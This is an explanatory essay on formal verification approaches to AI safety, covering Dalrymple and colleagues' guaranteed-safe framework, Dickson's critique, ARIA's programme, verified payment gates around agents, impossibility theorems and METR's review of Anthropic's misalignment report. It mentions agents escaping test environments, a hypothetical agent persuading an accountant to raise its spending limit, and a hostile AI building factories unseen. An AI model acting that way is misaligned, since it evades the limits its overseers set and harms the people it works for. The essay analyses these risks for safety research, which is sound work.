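In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

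The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier gets more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world (5) |
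| Specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | A proof short enough for people to read (10) |

They consider only the top three verifier levels strong enough. The lowest of these is a search for which one can calculate, after a finite time, how much remains uncovered.

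The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 10⁻⁴, this is 90 percent over 1,000 steps but only 37 percent over 10,000. Reaching 99 percent over 10,000 steps requires an ε of about 10⁻⁶. Engineers would need about 4.6 million realistic trials without an error to support that figure with 99 percent confidence. So the proof removes doubt about what the AI does inside the model, but engineers still have to estimate how often the model is wrong, and that estimate has the same limits as software testing.

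### What would a safe DNA synthesiser need?

Both papers use DNA synthesis as an example. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make it. In their proposal, the synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI "bioengineering agent" that verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit for each sequence.

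Their specification tells the agent to reject sequences that people could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept those that are good for health. Somebody has to define these terms precisely enough to classify cases like the gene for insulin, which lets bacteria produce a medicine that can kill in an overdose.

The world model has to connect molecular structure with disease, including what a cell does with the sequence, how the product affects a body and whether it can spread to other people. The verifier then has to show that the risk of each order is below the limit. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 letters, so nobody can test them all. A proof would need general laws that predict harm from a sequence, which biologists don't have.

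A narrower specification avoids most of this. Omohundro later explained that the idea was for a biosafety board to approve a list of sequences, and for the machine to make nothing else:

*For every sequence s, if the machine makes s, then s is on the approved list.*

This has the same form as the rule that users may access only what a policy allows. Proving that a program correctly compares each order with the list is quite feasible and requires no biology. The board has to judge the biology instead, and a researcher who needs a new sequence has to wait for its decision.

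The world model still has to describe the machine, including how the chip runs the program, how the valves release chemicals, and whether anyone could operate the valves without going through the chip. Chemical synthesis also introduces errors. If the machine got one letter in 1,000 wrong, it would make a 3,000-letter sequence exactly right only about 5 percent of the time, and most of its products would not be on the list. The specification would be false for the real machine, and engineers would have to replace it with a limit on the probability of making something dangerous. The proof would also cover only machines that have the check, so somebody with an older machine could ignore the list.

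### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of these proposals, and Omohundro replied in the discussion that followed.

Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols, whereas the danger is in the physical world. At best, a proof could guarantee something about a rough approximation of an AI system's behaviour over a short period. Fetzer had made a similar point about all programs, but Dickson adds that the approximation would be very poor for the threats people worry about most.

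Omohundro answered with the example of bridges. Millions are in use and very few fail, because engineers have good equations and know when they apply. An AI could prove in Lean that its design for a bridge follows the engineers' rules, and anyone could check the proof. Another participant objected that these rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand such an opponent, and saw this as a reason for stricter formal models. The objection is still serious, because an opponent clever enough to make proof necessary would also look for gaps in the stricter models.

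Dickson also argues that nobody has adequate models of biology or society. Omohundro replied that the known laws of particle physics and gravity account for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have formal models based on them. This does answer the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's older worry, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a proof of safety might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would deal with that by requiring the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate.

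Knowing the laws of physics does not let anyone calculate what a new virus will do. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

One proposal for handling human behaviour is that the model should list a range of things each person might do, and the verifier should check that the specification holds for all of them. This is sound but very cautious. No useful adviser can pass if the range includes a user who will misuse any advice, but somebody has to justify leaving that user out.

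They also argue that an AI could carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if accurate world models were possible, so developers should be able to build such models too. This is only partly convincing, because a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan, while an attacker needs just one plan that works and can adjust it along the way.

The two sides are fairly close on DNA. Omohundro denied ever proposing a system that determines automatically which sequences are safe, but the 2023 paper describes hypothetical design software whose designs would all be "provably safe for humans". The approved list is more modest, and Dickson's point about missing models of biology mostly doesn't apply to it.

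Dickson also objects that a model can predict the future only from a starting state, and nobody can measure the state of every cell in a body or the beliefs of everyone in a country. In some systems, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measurements that are 1,000 times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days.

Dalrymple and colleagues would infer the starting state from data and allow generously for uncertainty. A proof can also cover a range of starting states, for example by showing that a thermostat can bring a room to 20 degrees from any temperature in a given range. Omohundro stresses that engineers would design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. This is a good answer for the synthesiser's electronics, but it does not help with an epidemic, because nobody designed the human immune system.

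Dickson points out that a proof describes a design. A buyer can check the proof on a laptop but can't tell from it whether the machine in the laboratory matches the design. Someone has to physically inspect the machine to find out, and repeat the inspection in case the machine has changed.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that senses tampering, for example through changes in temperature or pressure, and then erases its cryptographic keys. One challenge they list for future research is proving that such sensors would detect every physically possible attack. They also acknowledge that hardware which disables itself is easy for an attacker to put out of action. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their proof certificates with the verification that made nuclear treaties possible. This comparison rather supports Dickson, since verifying those treaties has often involved sending inspectors.

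Both sides accept that a proof is only as good as its model, but they disagree about whether hardware can resist physical attack without regular inspection, and whether AI will help build good enough models in time. Progress in theorem proving supports Omohundro on part of the second question. In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as human PhDs by 2026, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. AI's ability to prove theorems makes the verifier much easier to build, but it doesn't provide the models that the proofs depend on, such as a model of a cell.

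Proponents and critics also disagree about whether verified infrastructure would be enough. One critic pointed out that a hostile AI with capable robots could build its own computers and factories out of sight. Omohundro's long-term plan requires all AI systems to run on a single verified infrastructure, and he considers the period before that infrastructure is in place the most dangerous.

### How ARIA's programme changed

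The largest test of these ideas comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder where Dalrymple worked. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described a £59 million programme. One part was a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. Another was to fund machine-learning research into the AI capabilities that the method needed. Six teams studied how to connect specifications with society's values, ethics and governance.

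ARIA cancelled the second phase of that machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, it explained that the programme's leaders thought they would probably have selected no team. After watching the last four or five frontier models, they expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help (ARIA, 2025).

Nora Ammann then took over from Dalrymple as director. ARIA expanded the work on tools, which it plans to develop into open infrastructure, and turned to applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is also spending £22 million on eight new projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA says the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

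ARIA gave AI progress as its reason for the change, so it was not conceding to Dickson. But Dickson's objections are weakest for the new targets, which are systems that people designed and can describe fairly precisely.

### Proving what surrounds the model

Containing an AI agent is a more limited aim than proving its effects safe. Developers assume that the model may output anything, and they prove properties of the software around it. They might prove that the agent is isolated from other programs, that it has only certain permissions, or that its requests pass through an interface that enforces fixed rules.

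Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices through a small program called a gate. The gate pays only approved suppliers, and no more than £5,000 a day in total. Let *total* be the amount paid so far today, and *a* the next payment. The gate pays only if

a ≥ 0 and total + a ≤ 5,000

The proof works like one for a loop invariant. The total starts each day at zero, and every payment leaves it at £5,000 or less, so it never exceeds the limit. The condition a ≥ 0 is necessary because a payment of −£1,000 would otherwise lower the total and allow another £1,000 of payments.

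The proof doesn't depend on the AI model, so it covers every output and still holds if the company replaces the model or an attacker takes control of it. The security kernels of the 1970s were attractive for the same reason. The company also needs to prove that the agent can't reach the bank without going through the gate. It could do this by running the agent on seL4 and giving it no capability for the network or the bank's keys.

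*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A formally verified boundary around an agent would prevent escapes through flaws in the boundary, but not through access that an operator had granted by mistake.

The agent can still do harm with payments that the gate allows. It could send £5,000 a day to the wrong approved supplier or leave an urgent bill unpaid. If it can write emails, it could persuade an accountant to raise the limit. The proof shows that

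*if the agent takes an action, then the action is permitted.*

To conclude that the agent does no harm, the company would also need to know that

*if an action is permitted, then it is harmless.*

The second statement is about suppliers, accountants and everyone else the payments affect. Proving it would require the kind of world model that the narrower aim was meant to avoid.

Actions that are harmless separately can also do damage together. One participant in the discussion of Dickson's critique gave the example of a program whose series of ordinary requests to an online database happens to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, a proof would have to include every system the program might contact. Stricter permissions reduce the risk but make the agent less useful, and some risk remains even if the agent can only answer yes or no, because it could give a doctor the wrong answer.

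Some interfaces have to check whole programs instead of single payments. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and must block any that would ever "open the safe". One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules with checkable evidence can approve every safe program while rejecting every unsafe one.

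The gatekeeper can reject the Goldbach program and carry on. Pérez-Acle shows that a checkable list can be enough if it contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle arose from deliberately awkward programs rather than typical ones.

### Do the impossibility theorems rule out safe general AI?

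Two recent papers make broader claims about general AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- It is *accurate*, meaning that it never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know".
- People *trust* it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
- It reasons at *human level*, meaning that it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

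The proof adapts the halting-problem argument. A program G queries the AI about whether G always stops, and loops forever if the AI answers yes. An accurate AI therefore can't answer yes. If the AI always finishes, G stops, and anyone who assumes that the AI is accurate can prove this in a few lines, solving a problem that the AI can't. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to AI systems that may never finish, to questions about whether a program enters a harmful state, and to systems that give roughly correct probabilities instead of definite answers.

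The definition of human-level reasoning is so demanding that an AI that could solve every other problem in mathematics and engineering would fall short because of one puzzle about itself. People have a similar weakness. A person asked "Will your answer to this question be no?" cannot answer correctly, although a bystander can. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their theorem rules out a trusted, accurate verifier that can handle every program people can handle, including programs that consult the verifier, but it does not rule out a proof that a particular AI agent will stay within its spending limit.

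*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that a system cannot be both fully general and verifiably safe. The paper defines a safety property as a set of acceptable input-output behaviours, and an AGI as a system that can compute anything a computer can and rewrite itself without restriction. Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it is safe. An algorithm can decide whether a single fixed, finite system is safe, but in the worst case it would take impractically long.

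The paper then considers self-modifying systems, in which a rule Φ turns each version into the next. Under certain conditions, including that Φ makes at least one safe system unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next version will have the same safety status. This is again Rice's theorem, applied to the property of keeping that status.

A system's safety can be certified to last even if the system never stops changing what it computes. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that this is possible only once the changes stop, but that does not follow. Suppose "safe" means that a system always answers with an odd number. The first version answers 1 to every question, and each new version adds 2 to the previous version's answer. A one-line induction proves that every version is safe. A rule Φ can produce this sequence and still meet the theorem's conditions by making some other system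 unsafe.

A more useful system could replace itself with a new version, but only if a checker it can't modify accepts a proof that the new version is safe. If the checker and the world model were correct, the system would never adopt an unsafe version. Gumbau Mezquita objects to a similar scheme because it would block safe actions whose proofs are too long. Blocking them would make the system less useful but would not weaken the guarantee.

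The paper also argues that supervision by other AI systems never solves the problem, because an adequate supervisor must be as capable as the system it supervises, and therefore just as hard to verify. But the 300-line Metamath checker can check proofs that it could never find. Gumbau Mezquita is right that a system can pass any finite set of tests and misbehave on every other input, but the paper wrongly extends this to all verifiers. The midpoint proof covered every permitted pair of numbers without running the program on any of them.

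None of this affects the dispute with Dickson. Developers lack perfect models of biology and society for reasons unrelated to the theorems, and having such models would not make the theorems false.

### What assurance frontier models have now

Companies deploy frontier models without proof that their effects will be safe, relying instead on tests, monitoring and written arguments about risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists independent verification of safety claims and enforceable containment among the gaps in Britain's regulation.

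In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report about *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The review was one of the most thorough outside checks so far. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

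METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. This is a reasonable basis for judging existing models, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.
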